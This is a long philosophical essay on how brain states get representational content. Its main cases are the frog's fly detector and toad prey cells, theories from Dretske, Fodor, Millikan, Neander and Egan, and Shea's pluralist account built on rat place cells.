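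Another problem is that the argument about "+" took the meanings of the numerals for granted. The network's inputs for numbers are 113 arbitrary symbols, with no plus sign among them. Suppose each symbol stands for twice its usual number, modulo 113. The symbols for 68, 57 and 12 now stand for 23, 1 and 24, and the network's answer is still correct, because 23 + 1 = 24. Since 113 is prime, any multiplier from 1 to 112 would also work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) treats the same task as composition in a cyclic group, whose elements could be rotations instead of numbers. The network's answers fix the pattern of addition, but a symbol stands for 68 rather than 23 only because the researchers use it that way.

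## The frog's fly detector: one brain state, several candidate contents

The symbols in the adding network stand for particular numbers only because researchers use them that way. Nobody uses a frog's brain cells as symbols, so if their activity represents anything, it must do so for some other reason. When a fly passes in front of a frog, certain cells fire, and the frog turns and snaps. Biologists have studied such cells since the 1950s, and philosophers have proposed at least three contents for their firing: *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing*. The frog has become a standard test for general theories of representation, and it shows whether people who agree about the natural facts will also agree about the content.

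### What makes the cells fire

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues report in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving. It will leap at almost anything of the right size that moves like an insect or worm, including a dangled bit of meat.

Earlier researchers had studied the frog's retina by switching small spots of light on and off. Lettvin and colleagues thought this could be misleading. They compared it to flashing lights at a man who reports clouds to a weather station, in the hope of learning his code. Besides spots of light, they showed frogs geometrical shapes and things that a frog would eat or flee from. They placed each frog in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere, moved objects over its inner surface with magnets, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve and from the fibres' endings in the brain.

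"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" describes four main kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve. One kind, called convexity detectors, responds to the curved outlines of small dark objects. A fibre of this kind fires when such an object enters the part of the scene it covers, fires more if the object moves in jerks, and keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to changes in the general lighting and hardly responds to objects lighter than their background. A large dark square makes it fire if a corner enters first, but not if a straight edge does.

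Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not respond when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But their general rule was that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most. By this rule, these fibres measure something about small, dark, curved shapes, and bugs matter only because they have such shapes. So the original study already suggests two contents.

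In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander complains that most philosophers have ignored what scientists learned after 1959. Later researchers found that recognising prey also involves several structures in the midbrain. The best evidence comes from toads. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) compared how often 20 common toads turned towards moving black shapes with how fast cells in toads' visual systems fired in response to the same shapes. They started with a small square and lengthened it up to ten times. They called the resulting stripe a worm when it moved along its own length and an antiworm when it moved sideways.

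With worms, the responses of all six classes of cell matched the toads' behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). The toads turned less often as an antiworm got longer, and only one class, T5(2), followed this closely, again with a correlation of 0.9. Correlations for the other classes ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. T5(2) cells are in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. Ewert and colleagues concluded that the activity of these cells roughly reflects the probability that an object fits the category *prey*.

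Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes later recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm appeared, a T5(2) cell fired rapidly and the toad then turned towards the worm. An antiworm of the same size produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. After the researchers destroyed a region that normally inhibits these cells, neither the cells nor the toads distinguished worms from antiworms. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains the cells made toads behave as if prey were there. So the cells probably help to cause the behaviour.

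Ewert prefers to call the cells "prey-detectors" and thinks "worm detectors" would be the wrong name, because the cells also respond to other things. But Ewert defines prey by the toad's own behaviour, as the shapes that toads hunt. In nature, these shapes belong to beetles, woodlice and millipedes as well as worms. Wang and Arbib (1991), who modelled the toad's visual system, describe the same cells as signalling a worm-like stimulus.

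The label affects when the cells' signal is accurate, but not what the cells do. Let S be the state that makes a frog snap. The table shows when S would be accurate under each of the three proposals.

| What sets off S | If S means *fly* | If S means *frog food* | If S means *small dark moving thing* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a live fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| a rolling lead pellet | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |
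| a dark scrap of meat on a thread | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| a poisonous fly | accurate | mistaken | accurate |
| an electric current, with nothing in view | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Lettvin and colleagues write that dangled meat fools a frog. The frog is fooled if its brain state S means *fly*, but if S means *frog food*, the frog has made no mistake.

### Causes, laws and the disjunction problem

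The simplest relational theory starts from causes. The height of the alcohol in a thermometer carries information about the temperature because the temperature controls it. In 1981 Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of such information, which Ryder sets out. Applied to the frog, it becomes:

*S carries the information that a fly is present if and only if, given S, the probability that a fly is present is 1.*

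By this standard S does not carry the information that a fly is present, because pellets and scraps of meat also set it off. S guarantees only that there is a fly, a pellet, a scrap of meat, an electric current in the brain, or one of the many other things that can make the cells fire.

That long disjunction can't be the content of S, because then S could never misrepresent. The disjunction would include everything that sets S off, so a frog that swallowed a pellet would have been right that there was a fly or a pellet or one of the other things. This is the disjunction problem again, which also arises for the mental symbol for horses because horsey-looking cows sometimes cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits the problem's best-known formulation to Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style".

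If the content is *small dark moving thing*, the frog is also right about the pellet, but this content avoids the disjunction problem. It describes one kind of thing, and S can still misrepresent, as when an electric current triggers S and nothing is there.

A theorist could relax Dretske's standard and say that S represents whatever it correlates with best. This favours *small dark moving thing* over *fly*, because both the flies and the pellets that set off S are small, dark and moving. But S correlates even better with small dark moving things that are close to the frog and in front of a paler background. The best correlate therefore includes the conditions for seeing the thing, which don't belong in the content. Ryder calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions.

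Another option is to determine S's content by asking which of the fly's properties S depends on by law. Ryder suggests that S arguably depends by law on small dark moving dots but not on nutritious blobs, since a motionless nutritious blob would not trigger it. But S also depends by law on the pattern of light on the retina, so a theory based on laws gives S the content *small dark moving thing* only if we can find a reason to exclude the retinal pattern.

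Fodor proposed to rank the causes. Applied to S, his theory of asymmetric dependence is roughly this:

*S represents Fs if Fs cause S, and other things cause S only because Fs do, but not the other way round.*

Ryder illustrates the theory with a carrot that someone mistakes for a pencil. Carrots can make us think of pencils only because pencils do and carrots sometimes look like them. Pencils would still make us think of pencils if carrots looked completely different, so the thought is about pencils.

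If small dark moving things stopped setting off S, flies and pellets would stop setting it off too. But if only flies stopped, perhaps because they had all turned white, pellets would still set it off. So flies' effect on S depends on that of small dark moving things, and not the other way round. On Fodor's theory, S therefore means *small dark moving thing*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented it.

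However, a fly sets off S only by producing a pattern of light on the retina, and the same pattern would set off S without a fly. By the same reasoning, S should represent the retinal pattern. Boghossian reports that Fodor answered a similar objection about cows by arguing that, with suitable background beliefs, almost any glimpse or sound can make a person think of a cow, so the thought doesn't depend on any definite set of patterns. But Ryder points out that this reply doesn't work for hard-wired perception. A frog has no background beliefs that would let any glimpse or sound set off S, and Lettvin and colleagues could describe in some detail the patterns that excite its fibres.

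Boghossian also argues that asymmetric dependence requires a possible situation in which only the represented thing can cause the symbol. Fodor had criticised rival theories for relying on such situations and presented his own as a way to avoid them.

Another way to exclude the pellet is to count only what sets off S in normal conditions, an idea the encyclopedia entry traces to Dennis Stampe's work in 1977. Ordinary ponds contain few lead pellets and no electrodes. But flies, frog food and small dark moving things all set off S there, so we still have to choose which of them S represents.

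### What the cells are for

In later work Dretske appealed to biological function:

*S represents Fs if and only if S has the function of indicating Fs.*

A designer gave a car's fuel gauge the job of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so a gauge that sticks is wrong. Natural selection may give jobs to parts of animals in a similar way. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories share the strategy of deriving the standards for correct representation from functions, understood as matters of descriptive fact.

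Ewert reports that toads distinguish worms from antiworms after metamorphosis, without any experience of catching prey. So if S has a function, it probably comes from evolution rather than learning. Frogs whose cells fired at passing flies ate better and had more offspring. Their response to lead pellets played no part in this, so S does not have the function of indicating that something is either a fly or a pellet. Dretske's appeal to function therefore explains how a frog that snaps at a pellet could be making a mistake.

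The detector's evolved function doesn't settle what mistake a frog makes when it snaps at something other than a fly, or even whether it makes one. Natural selection favoured cells that fired at small dark moving things, which were usually flies, which were food. According to Ryder, the small dark things, the flies, the food and patterns of activity in the retina could all appear in the explanation of why frogs have such detectors. Boghossian complains that facts about function become indefinite at exactly the point where the disjunction problem arises.

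(Theories based on evolutionary history also face an objection from an imaginary creature called Swampman, a molecular duplicate of a person that a lightning strike creates by chance in a swamp. A swamp frog would catch flies as well as any other frog, but it would have no evolutionary history, so these theories imply that its S would represent nothing. Ryder thinks this is probably the most common reason for rejecting the teleological approach. Still, someone who accepts the objection has no more reason to choose *fly* than *frog food*.)

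Ruth Millikan makes the function more definite by looking at the mechanisms that use the state. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains the idea with the calls that monkeys make to each other. One monkey produces the call and others respond to it. The content of the call is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. Applied to the frog:

*S represents Fs if and only if the mechanisms that respond to S need an F to be present in order to do their job.*

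The mechanisms that respond to S turn the frog, shoot out its tongue and help it swallow. They keep the frog alive only if it swallows something nutritious. So on this theory S means *frog food*. A poisonous fly makes S mistaken, but a scrap of meat does not. (Millikan applies biological function much more widely. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) she uses it to answer the sceptic about rules and meaning.)

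Karen Neander instead looks at the mechanism that produces the state:

*S represents Fs if and only if natural selection favoured the mechanism that produces S because it produced S in response to Fs.*

The toad's visual system responds to size, shape and direction of movement but can't respond to nutritional value as such. Neander concludes that the T5(2) state represents something worm-like, meaning something elongated, within a certain size range, that moves parallel to its longest axis. The corresponding content for the frog is *small dark moving thing*.

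Neander gives two examples in which the cells' accuracy depends on whether they mean *worm-like*, as this proposal says, or *toad food*. If the cells fire when a strip of cardboard moves past like a worm, they are accurate if they mean *worm-like* and mistaken if they mean *toad food*. Now suppose the cells fire in a toad with brain damage when someone moves a stunned cricket sideways past it. They are accurate if they mean *toad food*, because a cricket is food, but mistaken if they mean *worm-like*.

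Neander defends this choice by pointing out that, when scientists explain vision, they describe the visual system as extracting information from patterns on the retina. It must therefore represent visible features before it can represent invisible ones such as nutritional value. Neander can still accept that something has gone wrong when a frog fills its stomach with lead. The frog correctly recognised a small dark moving thing, but a response that usually gets it a meal failed to do so this time.

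Kenneth Aizawa makes a similar point in the Brains Blog discussion of Gualtiero Piccinini's post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* Suppose that primates evolved colour vision because it helped them find fruit. Their visual systems might still represent only red, roundish things, because eating such things was a good way to get fruit. So the fact that a visual state helped primates find fruit is not enough to show that it represents fruit.

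This is a serious problem for anyone who infers *frog food* simply from the benefits of eating. But Millikan has a principle that connects content with what the response needs, and Aizawa's example does not refute it. Further recordings would not settle the matter either. Even if biologists knew every cause and effect of S and its complete evolutionary history, Millikan could still say *frog food* and Neander *small dark moving thing*, because S stands in both natural relations, one to the things that trigger it and the other to the things that make the frog's response worthwhile. They disagree about which of these relations is representation.

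### Egan's proposal to let the purpose decide

Frances Egan thinks the mistake is to expect natural facts to choose one content. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the view in Egan's 2025 book as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism about representation. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, summarises it in three claims:

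- When we treat a mental or neural state as a representation, we do not presuppose a special, substantive relation between the state and what it is about.
- A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none.
- We always attribute content for some practical purpose.

A theorist may say that the brain state S means *fly* when explaining the frog's place in its environment, *food* when explaining how S helps the frog survive, and *small dark moving thing* when explaining how the prey-catching mechanism works. None of these is the real content independently of what the theorist is trying to explain.

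Egan's deflationism goes further than Horwich's. Horwich denies that a substantive relation connects "dog" with dogs, but still holds that a natural fact about how people use the word gives it its meaning. For Egan, natural facts limit which contents we may reasonably attribute to the frog's brain state S, but do not narrow them to one. If Egan is right, no natural fact gives S its content, so a case-by-case account of that content fails, as relational accounts do.

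In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan separates a scientific theory from what she calls its intentional gloss. The theory describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps it uses to compute it and the physical states involved. It also includes facts about the environment, such as which things normally occur with which internal states. For the frog, such a theory would explain how the visual system picks out small dark moving things, and would add that in ponds these are usually edible insects. That would be enough to explain why frogs normally get fed and why they occasionally swallow pellets, without mentioning what S represents.

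The gloss is an informal description we add because it is useful. It lets us divide the cells' firings into accurate ones and mistakes, and it helps us track what happens between the eye and the tongue. It can also stand in for a theory that scientists haven't finished. In Egan's example, the vision scientist David Marr called a structure an EDGE, which indicated the role it would have in the theory. "Bug perceiver" may have been useful in the same way before anyone knew how toads recognise prey.

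Egan also uses the gloss to answer a puzzle from W. V. Quine. A detector of flies is equally a detector of undetached fly parts, and detecting either would get food into the frog's stomach. Egan says that we choose *fly* because our theories are stated in a public language that treats flies, not their undetached parts, as the ordinary objects. In the discussion that Piccinini opened, Ryder argues that natural facts also favor *fly*, because the most natural explanation of why animals evolved a system for tracking objects mentions objects. Physicists likewise say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. This seems a reasonable answer to Quine, but it does not help us choose between *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing*, because natural explanations can mention any of them.

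### Whether the theorist has already interpreted the frog

Wolfgang, commenting on Egan's précis, questioned the separation of theory from gloss. A frog's brain states correlate with countless things, and he asked whether we don't already need an interpretation of what the states are tracking to decide which correlations are relevant.

Egan replied that the theorist starts with the ability they want to explain, looks for features of the environment that correlate with its successful exercise, and tests which of them the internal states track. Egan held that this does not presuppose that the states have any particular content. Wolfgang answered that this reply confirmed the objection, because calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, and we could also describe the same processes as chemistry or thermodynamics. Wolfgang also argued that if relevance depends partly on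 our purposes, then our purposes influence the whole theory and not just the gloss. Egan agreed that theorists describe what they want to explain in intentional terms, but denied that the explanation must therefore be intentional too.

Egan seems to be right about this. Lettvin and colleagues chose their stimuli partly by thinking about what frogs eat and flee from, but we can state their result, that certain fibres fire when a small dark object moves against its background, without deciding what the fibres represent. Ewert and colleagues compared stripe shapes, firing rates and numbers of turns, all of which we can describe without mentioning content. The researchers looked for these correlations because they were interested in hunting, but the correlations don't depend on that interest.

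This defence raises a problem for Egan, though. If the facts about how the mechanism works do not depend on our interests, perhaps the content that best fits those facts doesn't either. Neander makes a similar point. An ecologist who describes what toads hunt as prey needs the concept of prey, but the toad does not have to represent anything as prey. Similarly, a biologist can explain how toads stay fed without supposing that they represent food as food. The toads only need to recognise certain visible features that edible creatures often have. Of the three purposes, then, only explaining how the toad sees and recognises things requires us to attribute a content to the toad, and for that purpose Neander and Egan both choose the visible features.

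Neander adds that we can be interested in several abilities without having to assign rival contents. The T5(2) cells also help locate the worm-like thing and start the toad's turn towards it. So a more complete content might be that something worm-like is in a certain place, together with an instruction to turn that way. The toad could correctly represent the thing as worm-like but get its location wrong.

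Different scientific methods might still support contents that really compete. Neander answers that if two methods proved equally explanatory in the long run, the state might really have one content relative to one method and a different content relative to the other. Such explanatory usefulness would surely have some basis in reality. This is a strong reply to anyone who infers that content is unreal merely because theorists attribute different contents, but it is less effective against Egan's claim that the theory would explain just as much without any content.

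Neander's more general objection is that if content depends on a theorist's purposes, we still have to explain those purposes, because wanting to explain vision is itself a state with content. In the comments on Neander's paper, Egan replied that the account concerned only how cognitive scientists attribute content, and was not a theory of the real nature of representation. Neander then wondered how much they disagreed.

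That reply is harder to make for the 2025 book. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe the book as extending the deflationary view to perception and to everyday talk about beliefs. A scientist's aim of explaining vision would then have its content only relative to a gloss, given for some further purpose. Egan could say that this is harmless, because there is always another purpose to describe in the same way. But a naturalist wanted to know how anything comes to have content at all, and a series of glosses does not explain that.

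### Deciding about one frog

Perhaps a piecemeal theorist could find the base fact for S without any of these theories. Horwich's account of words suggests two ways to do this, but neither works here without something more general.

Horwich says we find out what a foreign word is true of by checking whether foreigners use it as we use one of our own words. But we have no word that we use as a frog uses S. We apply "fly" to dead flies on windowsills, and we call things "food" after reading the packet. Even "small dark moving thing" contains words we can use separately to talk about small pale things or dark things that keep still, and the frog has nothing comparable. So we can't settle the content of S by translation.

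Horwich's other suggestion is to look for the fact that best explains how the word behaves. For S, this depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why the cells fired just now, the best answer involves a small dark moving thing. If we ask why frogs have such cells at all, it involves food. Neander gives a good reason to prefer the first answer, namely that we attribute content to explain what an animal can recognise. That makes *small dark moving thing* the most plausible of the three contents. But the reason applies to visual states in general, so relying on it means accepting a principle that extends beyond this case.

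The principle is much weaker than a single relation R for names, numerals and brain states. In the comments on her paper, Neander accepts that different kinds of representation may get their contents in different ways, but expects a unified theory to explain when each rule applies. She also allows that lower levels of processing in the brain may have no determinate content, although she thinks a person's thought about a rabbit is definitely about a rabbit. If the frog's state is indeterminate in this way, we can explain everything the frog does and still have no reason to choose between *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing*.

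## The rat's place cells: a theory for some kinds of representation only

In a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory and navigation, some neurons, called place cells, fire only when the rat is in a particular spot. One might fire in the top right-hand corner of a box and another halfway down the left-hand side. Unlike the frog's fly detector, place cells also activate one another, and the pattern of connections between them resembles the layout of the places. So a naturalist can use two relations, one between a single cell and a place, and the other between the whole pattern of cells and the whole layout. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks both relations can give brain states their contents, and has built a detailed pluralist theory around them.

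*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) reproduces recordings of thirty-two place cells from a rat moving freely around a square arena. Each recording is shown as a plan of the arena, shaded darker where the cell fired faster. Different cells have dark patches in different places, so anyone who knew which cells were firing could say quite accurately where the rat was. The cells are not laid out in the brain like a map, since neighbouring cells need not correspond to neighbouring places. But cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, wherever they are in the hippocampus.

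Place cells also fire when the rat is somewhere else. While it rests or sleeps, they often fire in the same order as they did on an earlier journey. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* (2015) says such a replay lasts about 50 to 100 milliseconds, far less time than the journey took. Other sequences correspond to a route the rat is about to take. Shea cites recordings by Pfeiffer and Foster in which these sequences led to places where the rat had found food before, and recordings by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues in which they led to food the rat had only seen.

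These sequences interest researchers because a cell that registers where the rat is now can't by itself guide the rat to a distant goal. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) points out that the animal also has to represent the destination and work out a path to it. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* (2017) describes a computer model in which sequences of place cells run ahead to a remembered goal, sometimes along routes across familiar ground that the simulated animal has never taken. The model does not store individual routes, and its sequences can guide navigation.

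This shows that rats could plan routes with place cells, but not that they do. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a goal without a working hippocampus, as long as the goal stays in the same place. An animal might head for a landmark, for example. So a rat's success in reaching a familiar goal is weak evidence that it used its place cells to plan the route. Shea assumes that rats do sometimes plan this way, and asks what would then make the cells represent places and distances.

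### Why one theory may not fit every system

The theory grew out of an explanation of why earlier ones failed. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) observes that the main theories of content each drew support from different experiments. Neurons that respond to lines at particular angles suggested that content is based on correlation. Studies of animal navigation suggested that it depends on a match between the structure of the representations and that of the world. The honeybee's dance, which sends other bees to nectar, suited theories based on evolutionary function. Each theory had serious problems when philosophers tried to extend it to all representations.

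Shea suggests that these theories were trying to explain different things. What gives a state its content may differ from one kind of system to another, and states with content may share no property that sets them apart from other states. He recommends starting with a scientific explanation that predicts behaviour well, finding out which contents it attributes, and asking what content would have to be for the explanation to work. The explanation may turn out not to need content at all.

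The failure of general theories is only modest evidence that no such theory is possible. In the 2018 book, Shea says he will not argue positively for pluralism. He only wants to be free to explain animal signals in one way and place cells in another without first finding a condition that covers both. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, similarly limits his theory to mental representation. He points out that it is compatible both with representation not being a general kind and with representations being everywhere.

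### From a task to a content

Shea calls his theory varitel semantics, because both the relations and the functions (hence "tel", as in "teleology") can vary. It starts with what a system achieves. A task function is an outcome that meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised it, so that past outcomes of this type help to explain why the system produces it now. (For artefacts, a designer's intention can take the place of this history.)

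Suppose a rat once found food at a place T. It can now get back to T from many starting points and by many routes, and it is disposed to go there because of the food. Reaching T is therefore one of its task functions. Because a short personal history is enough for a task function, Shea's theory can allow contents in Swampman-like creatures, which theories based only on evolution rule out. For example, a swamp frog that had kept itself alive for a while by catching flies could have brain states with contents.

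The next ingredient is a relation between the system's internal states and the world that the system can exploit. Shea discusses two. The simpler one is correlation. A state's being F carries information about whether something else is G if it changes the probability:

*P(b is G | a is F) ≠ P(b is G)*

To be exploitable, the correlation must also hold for the same reason throughout the region where the organism relies on it. A person who falls ill after eating meat of a certain shade of green might avoid leaves of that shade too. If the leaves are poisonous for an unrelated reason, the person is right about them only by luck.

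Any state correlates with a great many things, so Shea needs a way to choose. He selects the correlations that directly explain how the system performs its task functions, and illustrates this with a simple machine that runs along a workbench until it reaches a charging point. One internal register, *r*, varies with the machine's position, and another, *t*, has a value that corresponds to the position of the charger. The machine computes

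*δ = t − r*

and sets the speed of its wheels accordingly, so it stops when the difference is zero. The correlation between *r* and position helps to explain how the machine reaches the charger from anywhere on the bench. Now suppose that light falls on the bench from one side, so that *r* also correlates with brightness. This correlation explains the machine's success only if we add that brightness varies with position. Shea says that its role in the explanation is mediated. So *r* represents position and not brightness. If some interference gives *r* the wrong value and the machine stops short, we can explain the failure by saying that *r* misrepresented where the machine was.

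The test leaves some indeterminacy. Shea accepts that nothing in a machine this simple settles whether *t* represents the location of a charger or of something worth reaching.

By Shea's test, the frog's cells represent nutritious flying objects. Their firing also correlates with small dark things, but that correlation explains how frogs get fed only if we add that small dark things are usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. Shea's answer is close to Millikan's, and it will not persuade anyone who agrees with Neander that content should explain what the frog can recognise.

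### What the cells and their connections represent

A single place cell needs only to correlate with a location to represent it. If a cell fires when the rat is at location T, the rat can use this firing to learn that pressing a lever at T produces food. The cell represents T because its correlation with T directly explains how the rat comes to do the right thing there.

Planning a route requires more. In a simplified version of Shea's account:

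1. The place cells register where the rat is.
2. Before the rat moves, several sequences of cells fire, each running from the cell for its present position to the cell for T.
3. The rat follows the route that corresponds to the quickest sequence.

In a real brain the search probably runs through many routes at once, but the principle is the same. The quickest sequence corresponds to a short route only because cells that activate each other quickly correspond to places that are close together. This match is a structural correspondence. Let *f* assign each cell to its place, let V be the relation of activating one another, and let H be the relation of being close together. Then, for any two cells *v₁* and *v₂*,

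*V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))*

In practice the match is only approximate, and V and H come in degrees.

Structural correspondences are even easier to find than correlations. If two collections are the same size, we can match any relation among the members of one by defining a relation among the members of the other. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded in this sense to the towns and rivers of India before anyone had surveyed the country. For a map to be useful, a relation that its users can detect, such as distance on paper, must match one they care about, such as distance on the ground. Shea imposes the same two requirements on brains. Later processing must be sensitive to V, and H must matter to the system's tasks. When the correspondence also directly explains how the system performs those tasks, V represents H.

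So when two place cells activate each other, they represent that two places are close together. This would be true even if the firing delays happened to match differences in brightness more exactly than distances, because only its connection with distance could make brightness relevant to explaining how the rat finds short routes.

Shea has a good argument that correlation doesn't fully explain what place cells represent, even though the rat learned the connections between the cells by moving about, and the connections therefore correlate with distances. If a new cell that never responds to the rat's actual position were added to the network, it could still represent a place because of its connections to the other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map picks out a location by its distance from the labelled ones. The new cell's activity wouldn't correlate with that place, so correlation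 between the two couldn't explain what the cell represents.

Structural correspondence can also apply to things other than space. Huys and colleagues had people move between six boxes by making three to five choices between left and right, each of which won or lost money. The players never saw the layout and had to learn it from the results. Their choices suggested that they thought through sequences of moves in advance, but often gave up on a sequence that began with a large loss. From the third box, for example, going left, right and left again would have lost 70 pence at first but won 50 overall, yet they tended not to consider it. In another experiment, by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, people learned sequences of six pictures, and while they rested their brain activity ran through the pictures in order. Shea suggests that the players may have planned with similar sequences, whose order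 matched which box led to which in the game. He presents this only as a possibility, since nobody has recorded the brain states involved.

### Whether the rat uses a map

Whether the connections between place cells represent anything depends on how the rat uses them, and the recordings leave this open. Elisabeth Camp, in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, asks when the use of a structural correspondence amounts to having a map, and distinguishes three ways in which a rat might use its place cells:

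- The rat might keep a list of pairs of places between which it has travelled. The connections between cells would help it to add pairs to the list, but it would plan from the list.
- It might run through separate chains of cells and compare how long they take.
- It might let activity spread through the whole network, so that each cell's position in the network matters to the calculation.

Shea (2022) accepts that much of the evidence about replay is consistent with the list. If the list is correct, the connections do not represent distance. The chains would make his account of distance correct, but only the third arrangement would justify talk of a "cognitive map". In reply to another reviewer, John Krakauer, Shea also concedes that the evidence does not yet show conclusively that these sequences guide navigation. Rats may rely instead on a successor representation, a stored prediction of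 which places are likely to follow the present one.

These concessions do not count against the theory, because it specifies which discoveries would change the content. If rats plan from a list, the connections between the cells do not represent distance, however well they match it. This is an advantage over a theory that would assign the same content however the rat used its cells.

Philosophers have used the notion of structural representation to argue about whether processes in the brain are representational at all. Artiga (2026) doubts, more generally, that the notion can serve this purpose, however we interpret it. Shea is less exposed to this objection than someone who thinks that all real representation is structural, because he also allows content that rests on correlation alone.

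### Alarm calls and bee dances

Correlation can be enough for representation, as it is in vervet monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and a monkey that hears one responds appropriately. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can easily define a relation among the three calls that matches this order. But the monkeys don't use that relation, since a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the leopard call. Each call represents its predator because it correlates with that predator, and the relation among the calls represents nothing.

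The honeybee's dance is a harder case because its angle varies systematically with the direction of the nectar, so a bee can respond correctly to an angle that no bee has danced before. This variation looks like the place cells' match between two structures, but Shea classifies it as correlation because a bee that follows a dance uses that dance alone and does not calculate with its relation to other dances. The rat, if it plans as Shea supposes, uses the relations between many cells to make one decision.

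The distinction seems right, and it depends on how an animal uses its signals. An observer who looked only at how well the signals matched the world would probably have grouped the bees with the rats.

### How piecemeal the theory is

Shea counts two exploitable relations and four sources of function (selection, learning, survival and design). Pairing each relation with each source gives eight conditions, each sufficient for a state to have content. Only the six that don't involve design can explain content in natural terms without presupposing it, because what a machine was designed to do depends on what its designer had in mind. Shea allows that there may be further relations and that his conditions may have exceptions.

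This is still far from a piecemeal account, because the condition that makes one cell represent T also applies to every other cell and place. We therefore don't need a separate base fact for the top right-hand corner of the box.

It is less clear how far the theory is from a strongly relational account. All the conditions fit one template:

*x represents y if x bears an exploitable relation to y, and this directly explains how the system performs its task functions.*

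A critic could say that this is the single relation R, and that correlation and structural correspondence are just two forms of it. Shea resists this view because he has no general definition of an exploitable relation. A definition broad enough to cover both might also cover many relations that have nothing to do with representing, and then saying that a state has a content would no longer explain much. That is a fair reason to keep the two relations separate. But Shea uses the same test to rule out brightness in both cases, so his theory relies on something general to choose between contents.

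### Salay's critique

Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, agrees that Shea has given cognitive scientists a rigorous method for attributing content, but denies that he has shown the content is really there. Shea argues that we explain a rat's behaviour better by mentioning what its brain states represent than by listing the local causes that lead from its senses to its muscles. Salay thinks this comparison is too easy, because a list of local causes was never likely to explain patterns in what a whole animal does. The serious alternatives are other high-level explanations, such as those of dynamic systems theory, which describe how brain, body and surroundings change together without mentioning representations.

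In the book, Shea accepts that some dynamic systems behave usefully without representing anything, but argues that in others, dynamic properties such as the rate of an oscillation might be representations. So it is an empirical question which kind of system a navigating rat is. But Salay is right that Shea has not compared the rival explanations in detail.

Salay also argues that Shea assumes realism about content instead of establishing it. Daniel Dennett and others hold that we attribute contents because doing so is a useful way to describe a system. They agree that neurons are real and can usefully be described as representations, but deny that anything further follows. Salay finds no argument in Shea that would change their minds. In his reply to Krakauer, Shea writes that "representations are not posited, they are discovered." He would answer Salay that correlations, task functions and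 the explanatory links between them exist whether or not anyone finds them useful.

This answer is only partly successful. If the theory is correct, a cell correlates with T and this correlation explains how the rat finds food. Those are natural facts, but the claim that representing T consists in them is a further one. Egan, for example, could accept every natural fact Shea mentions and still treat the content as a gloss. Shea says he is defining technical terms and showing that they are useful. If so, he and Egan may disagree about little except the word "represents".

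Salay's last objection is that Shea uses "content" in two senses, because a thought that lost its content would no longer be a thought, while a neuron could lose its content and carry on working. The contrast is real but proves little, because it compares a representation with a mere vehicle. The ink mark "dog" could also lose its meaning and remain on the page, and nobody concludes from this that written words have meaning in a different sense from spoken ones.

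### Beliefs and conscious states

The theory's most obvious limitation is that it doesn't cover beliefs such as the belief that Mars rotates. Shea sets aside any state whose content may depend on consciousness, on its role in justifying the person's other beliefs, on the practice of giving reasons to other people, or on a sentence-like structure. Most of the contents that first made philosophers want a theory have at least one of these features.

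Shea defends starting with the simpler cases on the grounds that they are hard enough, and that solving them would show how a physical thing can have content at all. He hopes to work upwards from there. In the book he expects beliefs and conscious states to need a different theory, or more than one, and in 2022 he was "genuinely unsure" whether an account like his could be extended to them. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it means the theory can't yet support the claim that all content has a natural explanation.

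Krakauer makes the opposite objection, that the theory includes too much. On his view, a system has representations only if it has some kind of internal model that it can use when it is not simply reacting to its surroundings. Shea's conditions are much less demanding. Under them, a plant that closes its flowers when the temperature drops has no representations, because it responds to only one kind of input and so does not produce the outcome robustly. But if the plant also responds to light, so that it has two ways of detecting the evening, some of its internal states could represent the time of day.

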